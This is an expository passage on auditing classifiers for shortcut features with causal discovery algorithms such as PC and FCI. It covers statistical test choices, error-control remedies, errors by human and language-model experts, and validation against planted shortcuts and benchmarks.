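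The χ² test for categorical data makes no assumption about the shape of a relationship, but it needs cases in every cell. Holding four yes-or-no features fixed splits the data into 16 groups. Holding four features with five values each splits them into 625, which would leave an average of fewer than six of the 3,538 bird photographs per group. Splitting the data also reduces the test's power, even when no cells are empty. An association with an 89% chance of being detected in a single two-by-two table has only about a 44% chance if the same total evidence is spread over 16 tables.

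Kernel tests can detect curved relationships without dividing the cases into groups. When Li and colleagues replaced Fisher's z with a kernel test, the selected features stayed the same. Filling in missing values by a different method raised the number of selected features for length of stay after surgery from 34 to 52. An auditor who varies only α may therefore overlook a choice that affects the results more.

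The auditor must also decide whether Ŷ is the predicted class or the model's score (its estimated probability). A score usually carries more information, but in the simulation, an ideal network's score has a correlation of only 0.016 with rectangles, about half that of the predicted class. With 5,000 images and α = 0.05, a test would keep the link in 21% of samples using the score, compared with 58% using the class.

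### Remedies and their guarantees

Several methods reduce these errors or make them visible:

| Method | Guarantee | Allows latent common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Stable search | The order of the columns does not affect which links survive | Yes |
| Conservative orientation | Separating sets that disagree about a collider leave it marked as ambiguous | Yes |
| Bootstrapping | None | Yes |
| Coherency check | A mismatch means that a test or an assumption was wrong | Yes |
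| False discovery control | A limit on the expected share of false links | No |
| Confidence region | With enough data, contains the true graph with a chosen probability | No |

Stable search makes results reproducible, including any errors. Conservative orientation deals with the hospital example. Before orienting a collider, the algorithm searches the neighbours of the two outer variables for every set that separates them. It would find hospital and prediction independent both with nothing fixed and with the marker fixed. The first result implies that the marker is a collider and the second that it is not, so the algorithm labels the marker ambiguous and does not clear it. Conservative orientation cannot restore a link that an earlier test deleted.

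Bootstrapping shows how much a graph depends on which cases were sampled. In the full set of patient records, age, haemoglobin and albumin were linked to length of stay. In 30 resamples at α = 0.10, the age and haemoglobin links appeared every time, but the albumin link appeared in only 37%. When Li and colleagues measured age at admission instead of age at injury, the age link appeared in only 7% of resamples.

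A link's frequency across resamples should not be read as the probability that it is real, because an unsuitable test will make the same mistake in most resamples. Resampling also adds false links, because each resample keeps the chance associations in the original data and adds new chance variation. Averaged over many datasets, a test at α = 0.05 therefore rejects true independence in about 17% of resamples, rather than the nominal 5%. The stability scores for birds and X-rays are subject to this inflation.

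Faltenbacher and colleagues' coherency check compares the finished graph with the test results that produced it, so it needs no further tests and no knowledge of the true graph. It would catch the lost link in the simulation. The graph R o–o H o–o V o→ Ŷ has an open path from rectangles to the prediction, which implies the two are associated, but FCI deleted the link between them because a test found them independent. The researchers also suggest repeating the check on subsets of the data to help distinguish sampling errors from violated assumptions.

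A related warning sign is a conflict in which two steps assign opposite directions to the same edge. Many programs don't report this conflict to the auditor. They may overwrite the earlier direction with the later one, in which case the result depends on the order of the columns.

Some wrong graphs pass the check. With 2,000 images and α = 0.05, the first test misses the association between vertical bars and rectangles in about 26% of samples. FCI then stores an empty separating set for them and takes horizontal bars for a collider. If it also loses the link between rectangles and the prediction, it returns

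R o→ H ←o V o→ Ŷ.

The collider at H blocks the path from R to Ŷ, so the graph is consistent with every test. It is still wrong, because horizontal bars do influence rectangles, and it does not indicate that circles are missing.

Jahn and colleagues offer a guarantee for a modified version of PC. It first estimates which pairs remain associated when all other variables are held fixed, and uses this network to choose the sets for later tests. It then corrects for the number of tests and leaves contradictory directions open. The false discovery rate is the share of links that would have to go before the graph claimed no false dependence, so it counts wrong colliders as well as superfluous links. Its expected value is at most

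(Δ + 1) · α + p,

where Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has in the true graph, and p is the probability that the first step misses a pair. If Δ is 4 and p is negligible, α = 0.05 guarantees only that the rate is at most 25% on average. To bring the limit down to 5%, the auditor would need α = 0.01.

Even then, the guarantee covers false links but not missed ones. An audit that returned an empty graph would have a false discovery rate of zero but would miss every shortcut.

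In *Interpretable Confidence Regions for Causal Discovery*, Kang, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) address both kinds of error by running PC many times with random noise added to the test statistics and returning a set of graphs. At least one of these runs is likely to keep a weak association that a single run would miss. To keep the set small, they raise the rejection threshold slightly as the number of runs grows, which filters out most associations that come from the added noise. They summarise the set by a central graph and a radius, or by a lower and an upper graph that enclose the rest.

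In 600 simulated datasets with ten variables, the single graph produced by ordinary PC often differed from the true graph, while the new regions usually contained it. The guarantee holds only as the number of cases grows without limit. Kang and colleagues note that under the usual assumptions no method can guarantee a given accuracy at a fixed sample size, because some real effects will always be too weak for it to detect.

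Both guarantees also require normally distributed data and no latent common causes, so neither covers FCI or an audit with yes-or-no features. Until a guarantee covers these cases, an auditor can at least run FCI at several thresholds and publish every verdict that changes.

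## What happens when the experts are wrong?

A false claim about the features can change an audit's verdict even if the expert has said nothing about the model. In the simulation of bars, circles and rectangles, FCI correctly cleared rectangles although the table had no column for circles:

V o–o H o→ R ↔ Ŷ ←o V.

Suppose an expert forbids any link between horizontal bars (H) and rectangles (R). This constraint is wrong, because horizontal bars make rectangles more likely.

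### One false prohibition

Common PC programs delete a forbidden link without testing it. If the FCI program does the same, and every other test gives the right answer, the search runs as follows:

1. As before, FCI deletes the link V–R, with the separating set {H}. It can still hold H fixed, because H shares a link with V.
2. It also deletes H–Ŷ, with the separating set {V}.
3. Three links remain, and they form a row: H–V–Ŷ–R.
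4. V and R share no link, and their separating set does not contain Ŷ. Ŷ is therefore a collider and gets an arrowhead on both of its edges.
5. V belongs to the set that separates H from Ŷ, so V is not a collider.
6. Nothing puts an arrowhead next to R. In the original search that arrowhead came from the row H–R–Ŷ, which needs the link the expert removed.

The result is

H o–o V o→ Ŷ ←o R.

The audit now labels rectangles a "possible cause" instead of "associated through a latent common cause", although the network does not use them. The double-headed arrow is also gone. It was the only sign that the table lacked a column for circles, and more images would not bring it back.

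The data clearly contradict the expert. Under Sani and colleagues' formulas, rectangles appear in 73% of images with a horizontal bar and 56% of those without. With 5,000 images, χ² is about 152, well above the 3.84 needed to reject independence. But the constraint makes the program skip this test, so nobody sees the result.

Some evidence of the error survives in the test results. The final graph implies that V and R are independent when nothing is held fixed, but the program tested that pair and rejected independence, with χ² at about 17. The coherency check of Faltenbacher and colleagues, which compares a finished graph with the tests behind it, would detect the mismatch but not identify which constraint caused it. If the auditor had instead deleted the link from the finished graph, FCI would already have found the collider at R, and R ↔ Ŷ would have stayed.

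### Wrong directions and missing columns

A weaker version of the same mistake has different effects. Suppose the expert accepts that the two shapes are linked but says that horizontal bars do not influence rectangles. This puts an arrowhead next to H on its edge with R. Since H separates V from R, H cannot be a collider, so its edge with V becomes H → V. By the same reasoning V o→ Ŷ becomes V → Ŷ, and the graph is

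H → V → Ŷ ↔ R ↔ H.

Two of these edges are wrong. H → V is false because a hidden number links the two kinds of bar, and H ↔ R should be H → R. The conclusions are nevertheless correct, since rectangles are still ruled out as a cause and vertical bars are now identified as a definite cause.

The audit is right about vertical bars only by luck, because the data also fit the rival explanation described earlier, in which vertical bars have no effect on the network. If that explanation were true, the same false claim would produce the same graph, and the audit would wrongly report that the network relies on vertical bars. No test could reveal the error in either case, because the wrong graph implies the same independencies as the right one. The false prohibition distorted the verdicts more, but a single test can detect it.

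Experts also choose the table's columns, and leaving one out can have the same effect as wrongly forbidding a link. When the table had no column for horizontal bars, the result for rectangles was also "possible cause". In both cases, FCI cannot identify the collider at R because a necessary link is missing.

### How far one error can spread

*From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a single false claim makes every link in the graph wrong. One variable influences three others that are not linked to each other. In an X-ray audit, the first might be the hospital and the others the marker style, the patient's posture and the brightness of the film. An expert wrongly says that the hospital is unrelated to all three.

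PC then removes the three real links and keeps three false ones, between marker and posture, marker and brightness, and posture and brightness. These pairs become independent only when the hospital is held fixed, and PC never tests them that way because the hospital no longer has any links. PC therefore gets all six pairs wrong, even if every test it runs is correct. FCI's extra round of tests would not help, because it chooses which variables to hold fixed from those along paths in the graph, and no path leads to the hospital.

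An obvious remedy is to let the expert's opinion count for something without making it final. Such *soft constraints* take different forms in different algorithms. With the G² test, a close relative of χ², some methods subtract a number p that represents the expert's doubt about a link, and keep the link only if

G² − p > the usual critical value.

Hiremath and colleagues, following earlier work by Wu and colleagues, object that the adjusted statistic no longer has a χ² distribution. The threshold α then loses its meaning, and the usual guarantees no longer apply.

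The harm done by an expert's mistaken doubt depends on the strength of the association. G² and χ² are nearly equal in large samples, so the simulation figures can illustrate this. The first test of rectangles and the prediction gives about 4.7, so a doubt worth one point would bring it below 3.84 and delete the link. The test of horizontal bars and rectangles gives 152, so deleting that link would take a doubt of more than 148 points. If p stays the same as cases accumulate, it matters less for any real association, since G² grows with the number of cases.

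Algorithms that search for the best-scoring graph can add a term for the expert's opinion to the score. Hiremath and colleagues point out that the two terms are on different scales, because the fit term grows with the data and the expert term does not. But when two graphs fit the data equally well, the expert term determines which scores higher, however many cases there are. A wrong opinion about direction can therefore persist even as a soft constraint.

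### Experts with a known error rate

The experiments on fallible experts evaluate graphs of the world, such as networks of diseases or proteins, rather than conclusions about a model. Most of them count correct links or directions, but a graph can score well on these counts and still lead to a wrong conclusion about a model. For example, the graph with the false prohibition contains three of the four correct links and no false ones, so its F1 score for links is 0.86 out of 1. Yet rectangles are still a suspected shortcut under that graph.

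If the software accepts every answer, even an expert who is usually right can cause it to exclude the true causal graph, because one wrong edge direction is enough. With ten independent answers, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. In *Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts*, Long, Piché and colleagues (2023) therefore accept answers only as long as the estimated probability of keeping the true graph stays above a chosen level.

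The earlier example of smoking, bronchitis and shortness of breath shows how the calculation works. The data rule out a collider at bronchitis and leave three graphs, which the method treats as equally likely at first. Suppose an expert who is wrong 10% of the time says that smoking causes bronchitis and that bronchitis causes shortness of breath:

| Graph | Errors the expert would have made | Probability of these answers | Probability of the graph afterwards |
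|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking → bronchitis → shortness of breath | None | 0.81 | 89% |
| Smoking ← bronchitis → shortness of breath | One | 0.09 | 10% |
| Smoking ← bronchitis ← shortness of breath | Two | 0.01 | 1% |

If the auditor tolerates a 10% risk of ruling out the true graph, accepting both answers is slightly too risky. The method can still accept that bronchitis causes shortness of breath, which is 99% probable, and leave the other link open.

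Long and colleagues tested this on four published networks, starting each time from the full set of graphs that could not be distinguished even with perfect data. They simulated experts who were wrong 10% or 30% of the time. At both error rates, the method narrowed the set, and the true graph stayed in it at least as often as guaranteed.

The researchers then used two versions of GPT-3.5 as the expert. The answers brought the graphs closer to the truth overall, but the method's guarantee did not always hold. The later version, text-davinci-003, was often overconfident, so the method underestimated the risk and accepted wrong directions even at cautious settings. On the ALARM network, the method ruled out the true graph even at a low risk tolerance, which the researchers attributed to ambiguous variable descriptions. Both models are long out of date, but the difficulty remains because the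 calculation needs the expert's error rate, which an auditor rarely knows.

### Experts who share a source

Asking several experts helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs*, Bazaluk, de Souza da Silva and colleagues (2023) combine repeated answers about the same pair of variables. Their method allows for latent common causes, which makes it more relevant to audits than most. The expert chooses among four answers: no link, an arrow in either direction, or a double-headed arrow. The model assumes that the expert is right with probability π and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. After N answers, of which n favour a particular relationship, the probability of that relationship is proportional to

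prior × πⁿ × ((1 − π)/3)ᴺ⁻ⁿ.

If an expert answers correctly with probability π = 0.8 and all four relationships are equally likely initially, one answer makes the chosen relationship 80% likely. Three matching answers make it 99.8% likely if the experts err independently. But if three radiologists learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook, their answers should count as one, and the probability should remain 80%.

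Bazaluk and colleagues prove that their method converges to the true graph if the expert does better than chance, which with four options means being right more than 25% of the time. The proof assumes that the answers are independent and that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. An expert who gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time beats chance, yet asking more questions would raise the probability the method assigns to the wrong answer. A language model with a fixed misconception behaves much like this expert when asked the same question repeatedly. With enough answers, the expert's input also outweighs the evidence from the data.

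In the experiments, a neural network first learned to generate graphs in proportion to how well they fit the data. The method then queried the expert about the pair of variables expected to reduce the uncertainty most. On three small simulated graphs with 500 cases each, and an expert who was right 80% of the time, it made fewer errors than FCI after a few answers. It also did better than FCI with GPT-4o as the expert on a well-known dataset of protein measurements, with several variables removed to create latent common causes. The simulated expert's errors were independent by design, so these results provide little evidence about experts who share a source.

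### Guesses that only change the order of the tests

Hiremath and colleagues avoid most of these problems by letting the expert decide only which tests to run first. In the original, order-dependent version of PC, removing false links early means that real links go through fewer tests that might delete them by mistake. Their framework, Guess2Graph, therefore starts with the links that the expert believes to be absent. If the expert is wrong about a link, the tests keep it anyway.

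In the simulation, the expert's belief about horizontal bars and rectangles would put the link between them first in the testing order. The test would reject independence, so the link would stay, and FCI could still find the collider at R.

The researchers built two versions. PC-Guess keeps PC's rule of trying small sets of fixed variables before larger ones. This limits the benefit of a good guess, because the algorithm can't remove a false link that only a large set exposes until it has tried the smaller sets. gPC-Guess tries sets of every size on one link before it moves to the next. Both converge to the true graph as the data grow, whatever the expert says. For gPC-Guess, the researchers also prove that the chance of finding every link correctly rises with the expert's accuracy, and that an expert who is right about at least half of the pairs does no harm on average.

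That last guarantee compares gPC-Guess with the same algorithm in random order, not with ordinary PC. In simulations with 20 variables and 100 cases, gPC-Guess was the most accurate method only when the expert judged at least 70% of the pairs correctly. On 100 cases of the protein data, its F1 score rose by more than 30 percentage points as the simulated expert improved, while PC-Guess's score changed little. With guesses from the language model Claude Opus 4.1, gPC-Guess scored roughly ten points above the data-only methods. When the simulated expert was worse than chance, F1 fell by about 8%.

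An auditor cannot yet rely on these guarantees, because they assume that the table contains every common cause. They also cover only which variables are linked, not the arrowheads on those links, and a verdict depends on both. Finally, the benefit comes from the sensitivity to order that stable versions of PC were designed to remove, so an auditor who uses a stable version loses the benefit.

### Language models in an argument with the data

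Another approach treats each claim as an assumption that other claims can defeat. Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, use a form of logic that looks for a consistent set of claims and drops the least credible ones when they conflict. In their four-variable example, education and race both influence occupation, and education and occupation influence income. Tests on a sample find education and race independent, which is correct, and also independent among people with the same occupation, which is wrong because occupation is a collider. PC uses both results and gets some of the directions wrong. The new method detects that the two results do not fit with the rest of the evidence, drops the weaker one and recovers the true graph.

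Li and Russo add statements from a language model that is given the names and descriptions of the variables but not the data. They ask it five times which causal directions the graph must or must not contain, and keep only the statements that appear in all five answers. This filters out random variation, but not an error repeated in every answer. As a safeguard, a statement can set the direction of a link that the tests kept, but cannot add one.

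Public datasets are a poor test of this method, because a language model may have memorised their graphs. The researchers therefore built 54 random graphs and matched them to real concepts in a database of causal claims from the web. With 5,000 cases per dataset and statements from gemini-2.5-flash, the average F1 scores were:

| Variables | Data only | Data and language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
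| 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The descriptions may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. Another language model wrote them with access to the true graph, although it had instructions not to state any causal link.

The averages also hide cases in which the statements did harm. When the statements were poor and the evidence from the data was good, adding them lowered F1 by 0.12 on average. This happens because the current software treats a unanimous direction from the language model as fact once it has passed the check that its link exists, and resolves conflicts by dropping test results instead. Li and Russo leave weighing such statements against the tests to future work. When the model saw only the variables' names, the worst average loss was 0.013, so misleading descriptions probably caused much of the damage.

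### What survives a wrong expert

These methods differ in what they still guarantee, given enough data, when a claim is false:

| Use of the expert's claim | Guarantee if the claim is false | Allows latent common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a forbidden link before testing | None | Yes, in FCI |
| Add a direction to a finished graph | The links are still correct, but the directions may not be | Yes |
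| Accept answers up to a chosen risk (Long and colleagues) | The true graph remains with the chosen probability, if the error rate is known | No |
| Combine repeated answers (Bazaluk and colleagues) | The result converges to the true graph, if answers are independent, errors are evenly spread and the expert beats chance | Yes |
| Order the tests (Hiremath and colleagues) | The result converges to the true graph | No |
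| Add unanimous directions from a language model (Li and Russo) | None in the current software | No |

No method in the table offers an unconditional guarantee for the whole graph and also allows for latent common causes. An auditor who uses FCI with hard constraints therefore has to check the constraints separately.

### Testing the expert's graph

The auditor can easily check a forbidden link before the search by testing whether the two variables are independent, first with nothing held fixed and then with other features held fixed. If every test rejects independence, as would happen for horizontal bars and rectangles, the expert is probably wrong. If any test fails to reject it, the link may still exist but be too weak to detect.

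Checking a whole graph is harder, because even a correct graph will fail some tests. Under the Markov condition, the graph implies a list of independencies. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2025), count how many of these the data violate. To judge whether that count is low for a graph of that shape, they shuffle the variable names on the graph many times and recount the violations each time. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs with no more violations than the expert's. A small p-value therefore supports the expert's graph, and the test rejects the graph if p is above 0.05.

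They applied the test to three graphs that specialists accept or have good reason to believe:

| Subject of the graph | Cases | Implied independencies that the data violate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein signalling in human cells | 853 | 8% | 0.03 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 398 | 50% | 0.03 |
| Delays in a cloud computing service | 432 | 22% | 0.00 |

All three graphs passed. An auditor who looked only at the number of violations would probably have rejected the graph for cars, since half of its implications failed.

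Eulig and colleagues also simulated experts who knew only part of the truth. On the real datasets, the average graph failed the test if the expert knew the links among at most 80% of the variables and guessed the rest. It also failed if there were at least half as many errors as true links, which is about ten errors for the protein graph and its 19 links. The test is therefore unlikely to detect a single false prohibition in an otherwise good graph, even though one changed the verdict on rectangles.

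The test can miss wrong directions completely, because reversing an arrow doesn't change the number of violations if the implied independencies stay the same. The researchers therefore also calculate how many of the shuffled graphs are equivalent to the expert's. If more than 5% are, they consider the graph too uninformative to test. With four variables, there are only 24 ways to assign the names, so p can never fall below about 4%. The test also needs a complete graph without latent common causes, whereas an auditor usually has a handful of separate constraints. A graph that passes may still be wrong, since the test is only one attempt to refute it.

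### Correcting the graph step by step

Experts can also review the graph an algorithm returns, correct it and run the algorithm again. Li and Russo cite one such procedure, by Ankan and Textor (2025), and note that methods of this kind need continuing human attention or repeated fitting.

Chowdhury, Rashid and Terejanu (2023), in *Evaluation of Induced Expert Knowledge in Causal Structure Learning by NOTEARS*, measured the effect of correcting NOTEARS's mistakes one at a time. NOTEARS searches for a table of weights that predicts each variable from the others, with a penalty for cycles, rather than testing for independence. At each step, the researchers picked one mistake at random, added the truth about it as a constraint and ran the search again. They did this for 160 random graphs with 10 or 20 variables.

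Requiring a link that the algorithm had missed lowered errors by 0.07 per variable, or about 1.4 errors in a graph of 20 variables. Forbidding a false arrow lowered them by 0.03 per variable. A forbidden arrow is less informative because it leaves two possibilities open, no link or an arrow the other way. The improvement was no larger than the correction itself would produce, although Chowdhury and colleagues had expected each correction to repair other mistakes as well. Confirming correct links that the algorithm had already found made no difference.

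Every correction in this experiment came from the known graph, so all of them were true. An expert who reviews an audit has no such graph and may remove a real shortcut, such as marker → Ŷ, because it looks implausible.

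## How can an audit be tested against a known answer?

Nobody has a correct graph for a real network, because nobody decides in advance which features it will use. Training adjusts millions of weights to fit the labels, and those weights act on pixels or fragments of words, not on effusions or text markers. Sani and colleagues therefore name validation as a limitation of their method, since they can't score a graph against known answers as they would a classifier. They suggest editing an X-ray to show a realistic effusion and checking whether the prediction changes as the graph implies. They also suggest asking users whether the explanations help them, although people may find a wrong explanation helpful.

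Even the simulation of bars, circles and rectangles provides only part of a known answer. Sani and colleagues wrote the formulas, so they knew what caused the response, but the audit is about the network's prediction. The network's accuracy shows that it used vertical bars and circles, but not that it ignored rectangles. A network that sometimes fails to detect a circle could do slightly better by treating a rectangle as evidence that a circle is present, and the verdict on rectangles would then be wrong. The researchers could have checked this by adding rectangles to images without them and running the network again.

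Research on causal discovery has the same difficulty. Andrews and Kummerfeld (2026), in *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery*, note that researchers validate most algorithms mainly on simulated data, because few real datasets have a known causal structure. Auditors of trained models have an advantage over, say, epidemiologists because they can run the same model on altered inputs as often as they like. But most published checks on audits don't use such experiments.

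### The three checks of Global Causal Analysis

Robeer and colleagues call their version of the audit Global Causal Analysis. They proposed three checks that require no known answer and applied them to their classifier of Reddit comments.

They first train a random forest to predict the model's output from the recorded features, with the modest results described earlier. A good score means the features contain information about the output, but a feature can be informative even if the model ignores it. For example, chest drains would help predict the output of a network that responds only to the collapsed lung.

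Robeer and colleagues then make two kinds of sanity check. The automatic check confirms that the finished graph obeys the constraints, for example that no arrow leads from Ŷ to a feature. This can detect a software fault, but any graph from a working program will pass. The manual check compares links among the features with what people expect, such as a link between the number of words and the number of characters. Such links would be there whether or not the model used either feature. The manual check is also open to interpretation. The graph for "positive" linked valence, arousal and dominance, and they counted this as expected behaviour while noting that researchers usually treat the three as independent.

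The last check is for stability. The researchers ran FCI on five random subsamples, each containing 80% of the comments, and removed all arrowheads, tails and circles from the resulting graphs. By majority vote, they combined the five sets of links into one agreement graph and compared it with the graph from the full data. With n variables and d pairs on which the two graphs disagree, the score is

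1 − d / (n(n − 1)/2).

The mean score across 20 combinations of features and labels was 0.988, and nine of them scored a perfect 1.00. Robeer and colleagues conclude that the method is stable and fits well.

The score is weaker evidence about the verdicts than it seems, because it is computed after removing the edge marks, which distinguish a shortcut from a harmless correlation. Without the marks, Z → Ŷ and Z ↔ Ŷ both become a plain link between Z and Ŷ. A feature could be a cause in the full graph and associated through a latent common cause in all five subsamples, and the score would still be perfect. The contradiction over valence described earlier would not have lowered it either. Robeer and colleagues removed the marks because a PAG allows seven possibilities for each pair of variables, which makes exact agreement a strict standard.

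The score also counts every pair that both graphs leave unlinked as agreement. The combined graph has 25 variables and therefore 300 pairs, only five of which are links to the prediction, Ŷ. If the agreement graph missed all five and matched everywhere else, the score would be 0.983. The reported score is 0.98, which allows five to seven disagreements, so all five links to Ŷ could be among them. An algorithm that found no links at all would score 1.00, because both graphs would be empty.

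Any two of the subsamples share about 80% of their comments, which accounts for much of the agreement between runs. An auditor could get a more useful figure from the same five runs by considering only the pairs of variables that include Ŷ and counting how often each feature gets the same verdict.

### Stable and wrong

An audit can reach the same wrong verdict on every subsample if the same error affects them all. For the earlier pneumonia classifier that responds only to brightness, χ² for effusion and the prediction was about 17. In a random 80% of the images, it would average about 14 and almost never fall below the threshold of 3.84, so nearly every subsample would link effusion to the prediction, although the network does not use effusion. Stability checks detect errors that come from the choice of cases, but this one comes from the choice of columns and controls, which all the subsamples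 share.

In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) propose running the algorithm on different sets of variables and checking whether the resulting graphs could all be true at once. In their example, two effects cancel exactly. PC's graph for one set of three variables shows X influencing Y, while its graph for another shows Y influencing X. Resampling the cases would not reveal this contradiction, because the cancellation holds in the whole population. Faller and colleagues prove that the output of FCI can fail this kind of check too.

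The simulation shows what such a check could find in an audit. If the first test misses the weak association between rectangles and the prediction, but every other test is right, FCI returns

R o–o H o–o V o→ Ŷ,

and vertical bars are a possible cause. Now the auditor removes the column for horizontal bars and runs FCI again. Rectangles and the prediction still appear independent without conditioning on anything, so FCI takes vertical bars for a collider and returns

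R o→ V ↔ Ŷ.

This graph wrongly implies that the network does not use the vertical bars. In the larger graph, V cannot be a collider, so the two graphs contradict each other and the auditor knows that something went wrong.

To measure how well incompatibility predicts errors, Faller and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, some with hidden variables, and ran RCD, an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. They compared each incompatibility score with the structural Hamming distance, the number of edge changes needed to correct the graph. The correlation was 0.52 after they adjusted for the density of the true graph. They also used the score to choose between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.001. Choosing by score gave the worse graph for 28% of the datasets, mostly when the two scores were close.

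Passing the check proves little, because even a useless algorithm can pass it. The researchers built one that orders the variables by a simple rule, then connects every pair with both an arrow and a double-headed edge. Its graphs never contradict each other because they never specify the size of any effect. An audit that labeled every feature a possible cause would also pass.

Other checks test further predictions from the same graph. Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, test a causal model on a pair of variables that they excluded while learning it. *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* (2025) proposes extra independence tests to detect errors, much as engineers add redundant bits to a message. Some of these tests are useless as checks because their results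 follow from earlier ones by the laws of probability, whatever the graph. The paper also states that nobody can verify a graph without known answers or assumptions about how often the tests err.

Auditors can also check whether the experts' statements are consistent with each other. Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating bivariate causal statements based on mutual compatibility*, start from a list of statements about pairs of variables. If the statements only specify which variables influence each other and which share a hidden cause, some combinations are impossible under faithfulness. In simulations, the number of these violations was a good guide to the number of errors. If the statements give the sizes of linear effects and agree on the causal order, they prove that exactly one linear model fits any such list, so they assess how plausible that model is. They expect a model of all the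 variables to attribute less correlation to hidden causes than the separate models of each pair do, and treat the opposite as weak evidence against the list.

When the consistency check was tried on language models' estimates of the effects among five national statistics, including income, women's schooling and child mortality, some models scored no better than random numbers. But experts who share a mistaken theory can be perfectly consistent, so this check has the same weakness as the others.

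### Comparison with random graphs

When researchers know the true graph, they usually report precision and recall for its links. Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, shows that random graphs can score high on both. In her example, the true graph has five variables and links eight of the ten possible pairs. She drew 1,000 random graphs with seven links each, and they reached a median precision of 0.86 and a median recall of 0.75.

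The reason is that most pairs in her graph really are linked. If a graph has m possible links, of which t are real, and an algorithm places e links at random, then on average

precision = t/m and recall = e/m.

If links are guessed at random, the number of correct ones follows a hypergeometric distribution, which also describes how many red balls a person draws from an urn without putting any back. Petersen uses this distribution to test exactly whether an algorithm's links are better than guesses.

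The earlier graph with the false prohibition on horizontal bars and rectangles had an F1 score of 0.86 for its three links. By her formulas, somebody who placed three links at random among the six possible ones would get all three right 20% of the time and score 0.57 on average. An F1 of 0.86 on a graph this small is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm works at all.

*Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) compares every learned graph with a random graph that has the same number of links. The new algorithm's graphs do much better than the random ones.

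An audit of a real model has no true graph to score against, but the permutation test of Eulig and colleagues makes a similar comparison using only the data. That test is too lenient for a graph learned from the same data, as an audit's graph always is. In simulations for *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026), most learned graphs scored better than random on the test, including inaccurate ones. According to the paper, this happens because an algorithm builds its graph to match the independencies in the data, so the graph will match them better than a random one does, even if many of its arrows are wrong.

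### Planting a shortcut

To get a known answer, researchers can add a misleading feature to the training data. They then know the shortcut was available, but still have to find out whether the model learned it.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted misleading patterns in nine training sets for language models. In one set, correct solutions to mathematics problems contained certain common words and incorrect ones did not. They applied each pattern to either 10% or 90% of the examples and trained 162 models. More contamination often reduced accuracy on ordinary questions, but in mathematics accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly in many cases. Accuracy is also an indirect measure, since a model could respond to the planted words and still solve the problem correctly.

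Müller and Berens varied how closely a misleading feature, stroke thickness, followed the label in a set of handwritten digits. Thick strokes went with high digits and thin strokes with low ones. Methods designed to prevent shortcut learning brought no substantial benefit until the match between thickness and label exceeded 85%, which suggests that the ordinary network relied little on thickness below that level.

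They also planted a shortcut in retinal scans by filtering out a narrow band of fine detail, mostly in scans that showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina. They trained five networks on different parts of the data and tested them on scans where the pattern was reversed. The average AUROC was 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so some networks performed far better than others despite having the same design and planted shortcut. An audit with the same result for all five could be right about some and wrong about others. The known answer therefore has to come from experiments on each trained network, because knowing how the training data was made is not enough.

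### Applause and laughter

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (2026) shows how to score an audit against a known answer. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes paired five target sounds with sounds that often accompany them, such as applause with laughter, and trained two classifiers for each pair. In the applause and laughter pair, one classifier learned applause from clips that also contained laughter, and the other learned it from clips that did not. Both learned the other four classes from the same clips, none of which contained laughter.

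The researchers counted a shortcut as learned only if the classifier trained with the accompanying sound did significantly better on test clips that contained it. Four of the five pairs met this condition. For the fifth, dogs with clocks, the accompanying sound made no detectable difference (p = 0.433).

The researchers then ran their audit, which does not use causal discovery. It finds the moments of a clip that most affect the prediction, has six audio-language models describe them, and keeps the concepts on which at least three agree. It identified three of the four learned shortcuts, naming laughter, male speech and speaking, but missed the wind in the bird classifier, for which it produced only "continuous sound". It also correctly found no clock in the dog classifier, which had not learned that shortcut. If the researchers had assumed that every planted shortcut was learned, they would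 have counted the dog classifier as a second miss.

The known answers are less certain than they look, because the clips with and without the accompanying sound are different recordings. Applause on a comedy programme may be easier or harder to recognise than applause elsewhere, even for a classifier that ignores laughter. The classifiers trained without the accompanying sound give an idea of this difference. The table shows how much higher each classifier scored on clips with the sound than on clips without it. The score is the average of recall on the target class and recall on everything else, and the last column is an original calculation from the published figures:

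| Target and accompanying sound | Trained with the sound | Trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, female speech | +0.268 | 0.000 | 0.268 |
| Applause, laughter | +0.075 | −0.098 | 0.173 |
| Car, male speech | +0.130 | +0.006 | 0.124 |
| Bird, wind | +0.176 | +0.083 | 0.093 |
| Dog, clock | −0.006 | −0.035 | 0.029 |

Even the classifier trained without wind recognised birds more easily in clips with wind, so about half of that gap is probably not due to a shortcut. By this measure, the one shortcut the audit missed was also the weakest of the four. For dogs, the test set had only 50 clips per class, which is too few to rule out a small effect. Adding a clock tick to the same recording of a dog would give a clearer answer for both kinds of classifier.

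### Benchmarks with known effects

Several text benchmarks already contain such before-and-after pairs. CEBaB, published in 2022, pairs short restaurant reviews with versions that people rewrote to change one of four concepts. The difference between a model's outputs on the two versions is the effect of that concept, which an explanation method should predict. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which presents a successor to CEBaB, reports that many popular methods estimated these effects poorly on CEBaB and often did no better than a simple comparison with similar reviews.

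*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies the same idea to existing test questions. It estimates a concept's effect on a language model's answers by removing or replacing the concept in the question, and uses the estimates to check the model's own explanations. Each estimate has a 90% credible interval, which helps when scoring an audit because an uncertain effect should not count as a known answer.

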